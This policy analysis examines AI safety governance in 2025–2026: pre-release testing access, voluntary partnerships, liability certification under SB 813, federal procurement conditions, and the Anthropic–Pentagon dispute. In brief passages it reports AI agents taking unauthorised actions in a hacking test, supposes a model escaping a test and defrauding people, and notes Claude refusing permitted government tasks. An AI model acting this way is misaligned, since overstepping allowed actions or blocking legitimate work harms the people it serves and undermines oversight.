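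*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) noted that a later test can still uncover problems but comes too late for the company to change its safeguards before launch. The article also pointed out that the institute had published an unwelcome finding a few weeks earlier. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld the next model for this reason, but a tester that needs a company's permission has to consider that a critical report might lead the company to refuse access.

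Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and two new OpenAI models, all launched on 22 September. A senior US official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request. It was only a request, but the administration had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models three months earlier, so both companies had good reason to take it seriously.

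A British statute might not have helped. It could keep an untested model off the British market, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there.

The White House gave way in October after British ministers lobbied against the policy, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named. When journalists asked how long the access would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement could be, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

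## 2025: the case for rewarding voluntary partnership, and the case against

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024 without any announced reward. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed rewards for companies that cooperated, including an easier route to government contracts and protection from state laws. Others wanted to shield companies from some lawsuits if they passed an independent safety check. Opponents replied that a government worried about dangerous AI should simply require safety measures.

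### What OpenAI offered and what it wanted

OpenAI was answering a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 of the responses. OpenAI (2025) proposed a partnership that companies could join or ignore, run by the Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. Officials would learn about the risks and abilities of new models and could test them on secure federal premises. Companies that took part would get:

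- an easier route to government contracts, including national security work
- classified information about threats, such as Chinese attempts to steal their technology
- protection for any information they shared
- protection from liability, including preemption (federal override) of state rules on the security of frontier models

OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down. It cited SB 1047 as an example of a rule to override, though Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed that California bill. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only Congress can preempt state law, so the Commerce Department could not have provided that part of the proposed deal by itself.

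OpenAI was vaguer about what it offered than about what it wanted. Insurance Journal (2025) summed up the proposed deal as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models. But the submission mentioned access only "where appropriate". It did not specify which models officials would see, how early, or what a company would do if officials found a serious danger.

OpenAI made its detailed purchasing requests in a separate chapter. It complained that FedRAMP reviews took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial ones. It suggested a faster path for companies that met criteria such as US incorporation, a recent outside test of their defences against hackers, and a model in the top 20 on a recognised benchmark. It also wanted quicker security clearances for its facilities, and temporary waivers that it thought could give agencies new AI services about a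 year sooner.

None of the suggested criteria for the faster path involved tests for dangerous capabilities. A company could have met them all without joining the partnership.

### What the Action Plan adopted

The Trump administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. McDermott's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, a law firm's summary, describes its goals as nonbinding. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), adopted some of OpenAI's ideas but not the exchange at their centre:

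| What OpenAI wanted | What the plan recommended |
|---|---|
| One federal office for companies to deal with | CAISI to lead tests for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" |
| Preemption of state rules on frontier model security | Less federal AI funding for states whose rules might make it less effective, but no preemption |
| Protection from liability | A review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, but no protection for companies that take part in tests |
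| An easier route to contracts | A shared purchasing system for agencies, but no advantage for companies that take part in tests |
| Information about threats | A new centre for sharing information on AI security threats |

The plan's main condition on AI suppliers concerned ideological bias, which has little to do with the dangers CAISI tests for. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on testing but thought the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

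For synthetic DNA, the administration sought a binding rule instead of promises. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus might order the DNA from a commercial supplier, so the plan called for requiring federally funded research institutions to use only suppliers that screen orders and customers, and for enforcing that requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The government could impose this condition because it funds the institutions. It also buys AI, so it could have put a similar condition on AI developers.

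### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification

Companies can also be rewarded through tort law, the body of law that lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them or damage their property. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a scheme that a state or Congress could enact. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI. He drew on a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The scheme would work like this:

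1. A government commission licenses several private certifiers that are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer chooses one of them if it wants to. The certifier sets safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. While it is certified, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm that users cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the certifier withdraws its approval.
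5. If a certifier is itself negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, which ends the protection of every developer it certified.

The fifth step gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because they could lose their own protection after a competitor's accident. Ball called it a blunt instrument. It might go unused, since a commission may hesitate to expose several leading companies to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

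Ball compared AI to the telephone network. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company, and he thought AI developers should have similar protection because people can misuse intelligence in endless ways. Otherwise, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI might write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them. He also noted that only about half the money paid in tort cases goes to victims. Developers would remain liable for their own conduct, for example if a model escaped during a test and defrauded people.

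The comparison is imperfect because a phone company does not listen to calls and cannot design its network to refuse fraudulent ones, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can often monitor how people use it. Ball himself lists both measures among the safeguards he wants developers to adopt.

California considered a broader version in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that Fathom sponsored. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have protected anyone sued over a certified AI system unless their misconduct was intentional. In the committee's example, a company notices serious problems with certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the victim's family cannot sue the company or the developer.

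The committee thought immunity would remove a developer's main reason to keep looking for dangers after certification. It also warned that certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume a certified developer had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise.

The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), dropped even that. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. It does not require any company to have an audit, and the state has until 2028 to set up the system for approving auditors. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so the final wording may give companies little they did not already have.

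Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom also promoted the idea in other states. Connecticut's legislature passed a four-year pilot programme in May 2026, with up to five certifiers. Fathom promised certified companies "evidentiary support" in lawsuits. According to BABL AI, an audit company, certified companies can use the certification in private suits over injury or property damage but not in suits brought by the state. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where, as Liu noted, Ohio, Utah and other states give organisations a defence against data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised standard such as NIST's framework.

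Whether a developer seeks certification can depend on how much legal protection it gets in return. In a hypothetical example, certification costs a developer $10 million a year, and it expects to lose $40 million a year in lawsuits over misuse. The developer would join in return for full immunity, which saves it $40 million, or for a presumption of due care that halves its losses, which saves it $20 million. But if an audit counts only as one piece of evidence and cuts its losses by 10%, the developer saves $4 million and has no reason to join unless certification helps it in some other way. Stronger protection attracts more companies but leaves more victims without compensation.

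### Arguments for voluntary partnership

Supporters usually begin with speed, since officials and companies can revise an agreement without waiting for a legislature. Ball observed that legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training had missed the first "reasoning" models, even though they were clearly at the frontier. A bill may also never pass. Liu gives the example of the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, and which had not received a Senate floor vote.

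However, companies can weaken an agreement as quickly as they can improve it. Certification with legal protection needs a law too, so speed is a poor argument for it. The governor signed SB 813 more than 16 months after its April 2025 committee hearing.

A related worry is that lawmakers will choose the wrong standards and be unable to change them. Ball wanted several certifiers so they could try different methods. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supported voluntary certification for its flexibility, but warned lawmakers not to create expectations too early about what rules should exist. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, preferred to update existing rules for each industry, according to MeriTalk.

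Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. He allowed an exception where someone can make a compelling case in advance that a technology will cause serious harm. People who agree with that principle can still disagree about whether frontier AI falls under the exception. Immunity from lawsuits fits awkwardly with Thierer's approach, because lawsuits are one of the main ways to deal with harm after it happens.

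The main objection to waiting is that the first clear evidence of danger might be a disaster. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying that regulation that waited for concrete harm would almost certainly come too late. A law can also require a process, such as an annual audit, and leave the technical tests to experts. In 2024 Anthropic thought it was not yet clear which tests would work and wanted people to try some first. By June 2026 it was calling for compulsory tests, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

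Government also needs knowledge that only the companies have. Developers know how they trained a model, which safeguards failed in early versions and what they plan to build next. Ball argued that regulators who know less than the companies tend to defer to them, and that specialised private certifiers would be harder to mislead, but he conceded that the American and British AI safety institutes had hired capable experts. Biden's executive order had required developers to report test results, so government can require some of this information. The case for voluntary partnership is stronger for knowledge that people share while solving a problem together, as OpenAI's engineers did with British testers in 2025.

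Ball also expected companies to be franker with a neutral body than with a regulator that might use the information against them. Companies also have reason to want an intermediary because sharing safety information directly with competitors could get them into trouble under antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum had begun to play this role by March 2025.

This argument is weaker when the government is also a customer. Under OpenAI's proposal, the office that learned about a model's flaws would also have helped its developer win contracts. A company might then hide a flaw from officials for the same reason any seller might hide one from a buyer. A binding law could also protect secrets. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for compulsory evaluations would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential information but otherwise leave them largely free to publish their conclusions.

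OpenAI and Ball both thought that voluntary arrangements would be easier on smaller companies. OpenAI wanted a "sandbox" where start-ups could try out products under lighter rules. Ball pointed out that any fixed threshold for "frontier" models will eventually cover smaller developers as AI improves and gets cheaper. But a law can exempt smaller developers by size. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring annual audits only for developers with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI also suggested a faster path for companies with a top-20 model, which would have helped few start-ups.

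Competition with China was probably the argument that mattered most to the administration. OpenAI said that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how narrow the American lead was. Ball thought that every month mattered and that a single bad court ruling could set the industry back by much more than a month. The Action Plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy".

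These fears are reasonable, but most of the 781 bills OpenAI cited had not become law, and neither OpenAI nor Ball measured how long any particular rule had delayed a model. A single national law would also resolve conflicting state rules, so preemption and voluntary partnership are separate ideas, although OpenAI presented them together.

Finally, the government is a customer, and customers choose their suppliers. The Action Plan recommended on this basis that agencies buy only from developers whose models were free of ideological bias. An agency that can insist on secure software can presumably also insist on a model that has passed a safety test. The argument is strongest when the condition concerns the product the agency is buying, and weaker when officials use contracts to control what a company does elsewhere, because they are then regulating without a vote in Congress. The government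 also differs from a private customer because it spends public money and can make laws.

### Arguments against voluntary partnership

The simplest objection to voluntary partnership is that careless companies can stay out. If the reward is federal contracts, a developer that sells only to consumers gives up little by ignoring it. A coalition of California groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the best option was to regulate AI like other products that could do substantial harm.

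Ball answered that only a few companies build frontier models, and others tend to copy them. Legal protection also appeals to companies that never sell to the government, because they can still be sued. But protection from American lawsuits may be worth least to foreign developers, who are also the hardest for American regulators to reach. Ball gave the example of Manus, a Chinese product that used models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba. If Manus caused harm, he thought, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue.

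A company that spends an extra month on tests can also lose business to less careful rivals, whereas a law would make them all spend that month. The California coalition feared that immunity would make this problem worse by letting a developer under commercial pressure rush out an unsafe product without paying for the damage. Ball expected certification to be good for business because large companies would want to buy from certified developers. That is plausible for buyers such as banks and hospitals, but certification is less likely to sway people choosing a free chatbot.

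Voluntary promises are also easy to rewrite. OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025, a month after proposing the partnership, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. A company might have good reasons for such changes, and government policy changes too, as it did when Trump rescinded Biden's order. Writing a promise into a contract helps only if officials are willing to enforce it.

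Liu argued that outsiders can learn little about how voluntary standards are made or whether companies follow them, and that this could damage public trust. She cited a Pew survey in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. That finding counts at least as much against binding rules, which the same government would enforce.

Independent auditors could help, but there were few of them. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They were arguing against compulsory audits, but the shortage is also a problem for voluntary certification, which needs the same auditors and creates less demand for them. Certification also does not guarantee openness. Under SB 813, California's approved auditors must report each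 year on their methods and funding, but they do not have to publish what they found in any particular model.

Another difficulty with relying on government purchasing is that agencies want powerful AI as well as safe AI. The Action Plan called for every federal employee whose work could benefit to have access to advanced language models, as far as practicable. An official who needs a model urgently has a reason to overlook a poor test result, especially if no other company offers anything as good. Agencies do care about some kinds of safety, and the plan warned that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. The conflict is likely to be worst over dangers that fall mainly on other people, such as a model that works well for the agency but could help a terrorist make a weapon.

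Officials with wide discretion over who gets a reward can give it as a favour. Ball argued that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from the companies it oversees and from professions that fear competition from AI. An agency that hands out contracts and legal protection would attract lobbying too. Officials might also use rewards for political purposes, a concern that grew during the later dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

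Private certifiers could have conflicts of interest too. Fathom hoped to become a certifier under SB 813, the bill it sponsored, and the California coalition doubted whether anyone else in the country could meet the requirements. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, which removes one conflict of interest. Published criteria and a choice of certifiers would reduce the risk further. The bill's final version also forbids auditors from accepting payment that depends on their conclusions.

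The last objection is that voluntary schemes can delay laws. OpenAI's proposal would have done so openly by removing state rules in exchange for cooperation, without replacing them with binding federal rules. Liu feared "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability", although she thought voluntary measures were a good place to start. Such measures can train testers and show which rules work, so that lawmakers can copy them. A draft federal bill of June 2026 included licensed private auditors, an idea from the voluntary proposals, and would make their audits compulsory for large frontier developers. Although only a draft, the bill is some evidence that voluntary schemes can lead to laws.

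### What evidence would settle the arguments

Each argument predicts something about how companies or officials will behave:

| Argument | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **For:** voluntary terms are quick to revise | Companies and officials tighten tests soon after discovering a new danger | Most revisions weaken the terms, or take as long as a law |
| Companies have knowledge that government needs | Testers find serious problems with help that no law required | Testers learn as much from companies that must cooperate |
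| Companies are franker with a partner | They volunteer damaging findings, and share less once disclosure is compulsory | They share as much under a legal duty, or cut off testers who publish criticism |
| Laws fix standards too early | Tests written into law soon become useless | Laws that require a process still work as models change |
| Smaller companies pay less | Small developers join and win government business | Only large companies join, while laws exempt small ones |
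| Binding rules help China | Developers delay models or move work abroad because of a law | Developers covered by a law keep their lead |
| A buyer may choose its suppliers | Conditions concern the product and apply to every bidder | Officials use contracts to punish unrelated conduct |
| **Against:** careless companies stay out | A company outside the scheme causes a serious incident | Outsiders adopt the same safeguards to satisfy customers or suppliers |
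| Competition punishes care | A developer drops a safeguard because a rival lacks it | Developers delay risky models and keep their customers |
| Companies rewrite promises | They weaken promises when keeping them becomes expensive | They keep or strengthen promises at real cost |
| Outsiders cannot check | A leak or investigation reveals breaches that nobody had noticed | Auditors publish unwelcome findings and keep their access |
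| Buyers also want capability | An agency uses a powerful model despite a failed safety test | An agency rejects the most capable model on safety grounds |
| Rewards become favours | Contracts or approvals follow political ties | Critics of the administration win business on the same published terms |
| Voluntary schemes delay laws | Lawmakers cite a scheme as a reason to reject a bill | Lawmakers turn terms that worked into binding rules |

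## 2025 to mid-2026: federal purchasing as a source of requirements

OpenAI's 2025 proposal treated government contracts as a reward for companies that cooperate. Contracts can also make cooperation compulsory in practice, because a company that wants the business has to accept the buyer's terms. By mid-2026 federal agencies had attached several new conditions to the AI they bought, though few had much to do with safety. The Defense Department had also used its purchasing power against Anthropic, which refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models.

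### Three routes from voluntary to compulsory

Tillipman identified three routes by which purchasing can turn a voluntary scheme into a requirement. The most visible is a statute, such as Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998. Section 508 requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, but it does not regulate ordinary commercial sales. Suppliers had to document compliance, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents. Suppliers also found it cheaper to make one accessible product than separate federal and commercial versions.

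Formal action by the executive branch is usually quicker. The president signs an order, OMB tells agencies how to carry it out, and the agencies write contract clauses. They do not have to wait for the Federal Acquisition Regulation to change, because they can approve a "deviation" from it for a whole class of contracts.

An agency can also act through the terms of a single contract, without a new rule. It might count participation in government testing when it compares bids, or a main contractor might require participation from its suppliers. This route is the hardest for outsiders to track because the terms are scattered across thousands of solicitations and contracts.

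### Pass/fail conditions and rating advantages

Whether an agency makes government testing a pass/fail condition or a scored one can change which company wins a contract. Under a pass/fail condition, a company that skipped the tests cannot win. Suppose instead that the agency scores bids out of 100 and reserves 10 of those points for models that have been through government testing. Company A's model has been tested and scores 80 on everything else, for a total of 90. Company B skipped the tests. If B scores 85 on everything else, it loses because it skipped them. If B earns all 90 of the other points, the two companies tie, and a slightly lower price might decide the contract.

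With a rating advantage, an agency can therefore still buy a very capable model that nobody in government has tested. A pass/fail condition prevents that, but it could leave the agency with one eligible supplier or none, which would put officials under pressure to waive the condition.

Most agencies lack the specialists, equipment and classified threat information to test a frontier model themselves. Tillipman expects them to rely on a shared credential, so going through the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could help a company even where no solicitation requires it. She stresses that the credential would not be a seal of approval, because the review is for models powerful enough to be dangerous.

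### Subcontractors and false certification

Main contractors pass duties down to their AI suppliers partly to protect themselves from false certification and partly because some clauses require it. The Energy Department's clause on unbiased AI, for example, applies to subcontractors at every tier.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can bring the case and keep part of the money. If an agency paid $10 million for a system because of a false certification, and a court treated the whole payment as the loss, the company would owe $30 million before penalties. The falsehood must be "material", meaning important enough to affect the government's decision to pay, so agencies now declare their AI conditions material in advance.

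The Trump administration has used contract certifications in the same way to enforce its policies on diversity programmes. Contractors challenged them in court, but *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026) reported that the effort had avoided further court review for the time being.

False certification is easiest to prove when the requirement is precise. A claim that a model is neutral is much harder to disprove than a claim that it passed a named test on a given date, so the act would probably work better for safety tests than for most of the conditions agencies have imposed.

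### The precedents

| Programme | How it began | What gave it force |
|---|---|---|
| Section 508 | A statute, strengthened in 1998 | Agencies must buy accessible technology |
| FedRAMP, for the security of cloud services | OMB guidance in 2011 | Suppliers needed it to sell to agencies; Congress wrote it into law in 2022 |
| CMMC, for the security of defence contractors | A 2010 executive order on sensitive unclassified information | A clause that began to appear in defence contracts in November 2025 |
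| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | A 2013 executive order; NIST published the framework in 2014 | Audits from 2016, budget reviews from 2017, then contracts |
| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights | A voluntary code in 2012 | Nothing; the draft act of 2015 found no sponsor |

The privacy code had problems besides the government's lack of purchasing leverage, which Liu blamed for its failure. Industry called the draft act a barrier to innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. This dispute might have defeated the bill even if the government had been Facebook's largest customer.

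The successful programmes are encouraging for anyone who wants to use purchasing for AI safety, but they were often slow. CMMC took 15 years to get from an executive order to a contract clause, partly because contractors fought it and narrowed it. The precedent is also limited because FedRAMP, CMMC and the NIST framework all protect the government's own information, while many of the dangers from AI fall on other people.

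Section 508 changed products for everyone, but federal purchasing conditions on AI may not. Anthropic already makes separate models for national security customers, called Claude Gov, and by January 2026 it allowed the Defense Department to use its models in ways that it prohibited for ordinary subscribers. A developer with separate government and commercial versions can meet a federal condition in the first without changing the second.

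### The conditions that agencies imposed

The main government-wide rules come from President Trump's July 2025 order on ideological bias, which OMB put into practice with memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, the memo requires language models to answer factual questions truthfully and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must include the requirements in new solicitations for language models and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. A supplier that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract. The memo does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there.

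GSA went further in a draft clause it published on 6 March 2026, a week after the government's break with Anthropic. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that suppliers would have to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI for any lawful government purpose, and could not limit legitimate federal use by contract or by technical means. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so under a strict reading, ordinary safety training might have breached the clause.

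The draft also required American-made AI, restricted suppliers' use of government data, and allowed unannounced checks for bias, according to Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026). Contractors would have had to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with rules other than US federal ones. A developer that had added a safeguard to satisfy a state or foreign law would have had to report it, and this could apparently have counted against the product.

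GSA gave the public two weeks to comment and later revised the draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting in August, particularly to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the neutrality rules. GSA then issued the clause as a deviation, ahead of formal rulemaking. It included some of the changes industry groups had requested and took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). This was less than eight months after the first draft, and Congress was not involved.

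| Condition | What it asks of suppliers | Connection with safety |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-26-04, December 2025 | Truthful and politically neutral language models | Accuracy |
| Defense Department AI strategy, January 2026 | Permission for "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services | Removes suppliers' own restrictions |
| GSA draft clause, March 2026 | A licence for any lawful purpose, American AI, neutrality, limits on use of data | Protection of government data |
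| Energy Department clause, 2026 | Compliance with the OMB principles, by subcontractors too | Accuracy |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, June 2026 | No pattern of conduct at odds with the memorandum's AI policies | Depends on the conduct |
| Defense Department contract templates, October 2026 | Compliance with the OMB principles, with documents to show it | Accuracy; sometimes details of tests and safeguards |

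None of the six, as reported, makes a sale depend on tests for the dangers CAISI looks for, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. Truthfulness matters to safety in a broad sense, since an official who relies on a false answer can do harm, and agencies must also vet software for ordinary security. But although the government had testers, agreements with five developers and a large AI budget, it did not make its purchases depend on the test results.

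Memorandum 11 has the harshest penalty. It tells defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. A developer could presumably lose business for its general conduct, even if nothing is wrong with its product.

The October templates come closest to a model for a safety clause. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes a procedure in which the Defense Department gives written notice of an apparent violation and the contractor has 15 business days to respond. For riskier systems, officials may ask how the developer trained and evaluated the AI model and what safeguards it added. An agency could replace "biased output" with "failed safety test" and keep most of the other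 terms.

### What federal business is worth to a developer

The published contracts are small for companies of this size. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later GSA arranged for all three branches of government to use Claude for $1. A licence at that price earns the developer no profit, but it gets officials used to the product and brings what Liu calls the reputational value of government adoption, which can help sales to states and private firms.

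The low price also weakens the government's position, because an agency that pays almost nothing for a model has little payment to withhold and can only threaten to stop using it.

Business from contractors matters much more than the contract itself. Anthropic told a court that a full federal ban would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department, and would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the potential loss was at least 20 times the contract's yearly ceiling. The contract was therefore worth at most 5% of Anthropic's expected 2026 revenue, and probably far less.

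These figures give a rough size for *g*, the reward from government business in the decision rule for keeping a promise. The table assumes, for illustration only, that a developer keeps 20% of its sales as profit.

| What a safety condition puts at stake | Sales per year | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|
| A chance of winning a $100 million contract that is 20 percentage points better | $20 million | $4 million |
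| The whole $100 million contract | $100 million | $20 million |
| Everything that Anthropic said the ban endangered, at the low end | $2 billion | $400 million |

In the example given with the rule, a company spends $20 million a year on outside tests. A rating advantage on one contract would be worth less than the tests cost, and the whole contract would barely cover them. Meeting a condition that contractors had to pass on to their AI suppliers could be worth 20 times the cost of the tests.

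The figure in the last row is probably too high for an ordinary safety clause. It comes from a company that was trying to prove serious harm, although the government submitted nothing to rebut it. It also assumes a ban on all business between Anthropic and any military contractor, including business unrelated to the military, which a court later found officials had no authority to order. Even a tenth of it would be $40 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of testing but perhaps not enough to make a company hold back its best model while competitors released theirs.

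### The dispute over Claude: what each side wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. Anthropic's terms had always barred the defence department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The department accepted those terms for about two years, and during that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

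In autumn 2025 the department asked for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

The department argued that elected leaders and the law decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should have no veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Commanders need to know that the software they depend on will work, and a model can have its maker's restrictions built in, whatever the contract says.

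Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also showed that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

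The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

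Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and GSA immediately removed Claude from its USAi platform. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

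### Two laws and two results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals. This explains much of the confusion in early reports, some of which described the designation as blocked when only one of the two designations was.

On 26 March the federal trial court for northern California temporarily stopped Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the older law, known as section 3252. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That designation has been in force ever since. The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

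| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the department, 2 to 1 |
| Who can pose a "supply chain risk" under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
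| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |

The difference in wording explains the results on the statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court counted training a model to refuse tasks as "manipulating" it, even without a bad motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law covered "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

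On the free speech claim, the courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Rita Lin in California relied on the timing and what officials wrote. The department's memo said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave more weight to the refusal and to the uncertainty that followed the questions about the military operation.

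The appeals court also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The fear that Anthropic would secretly alter a model seems weak on the evidence in Lin's order. The department's narrower complaint, that it did not want a supplier who limited lawful uses, was real and did not depend on that fear.

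The department may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their commercial business. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the request by late November.

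### Purchasing power as a safety tool

The dispute is the clearest test so far of how much pressure the government can apply as a customer. Several agencies cut off Claude within days. Defence contractors began to review their reliance on it, and one Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The pressure did not make Anthropic drop either restriction, although the company estimated that billions of dollars were at stake.

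The department did not need Anthropic to agree, because it could buy elsewhere. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A safety condition would likewise be most effective when several good models could meet it, and least effective when the only model that failed was the one officials most wanted.

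Officials still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, a few weeks after the designations, the White House was discussing cooperation on the company's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. If the government struggles to do without a company it has called a national security risk, it would probably also struggle to reject a leading model over a disappointing safety test.

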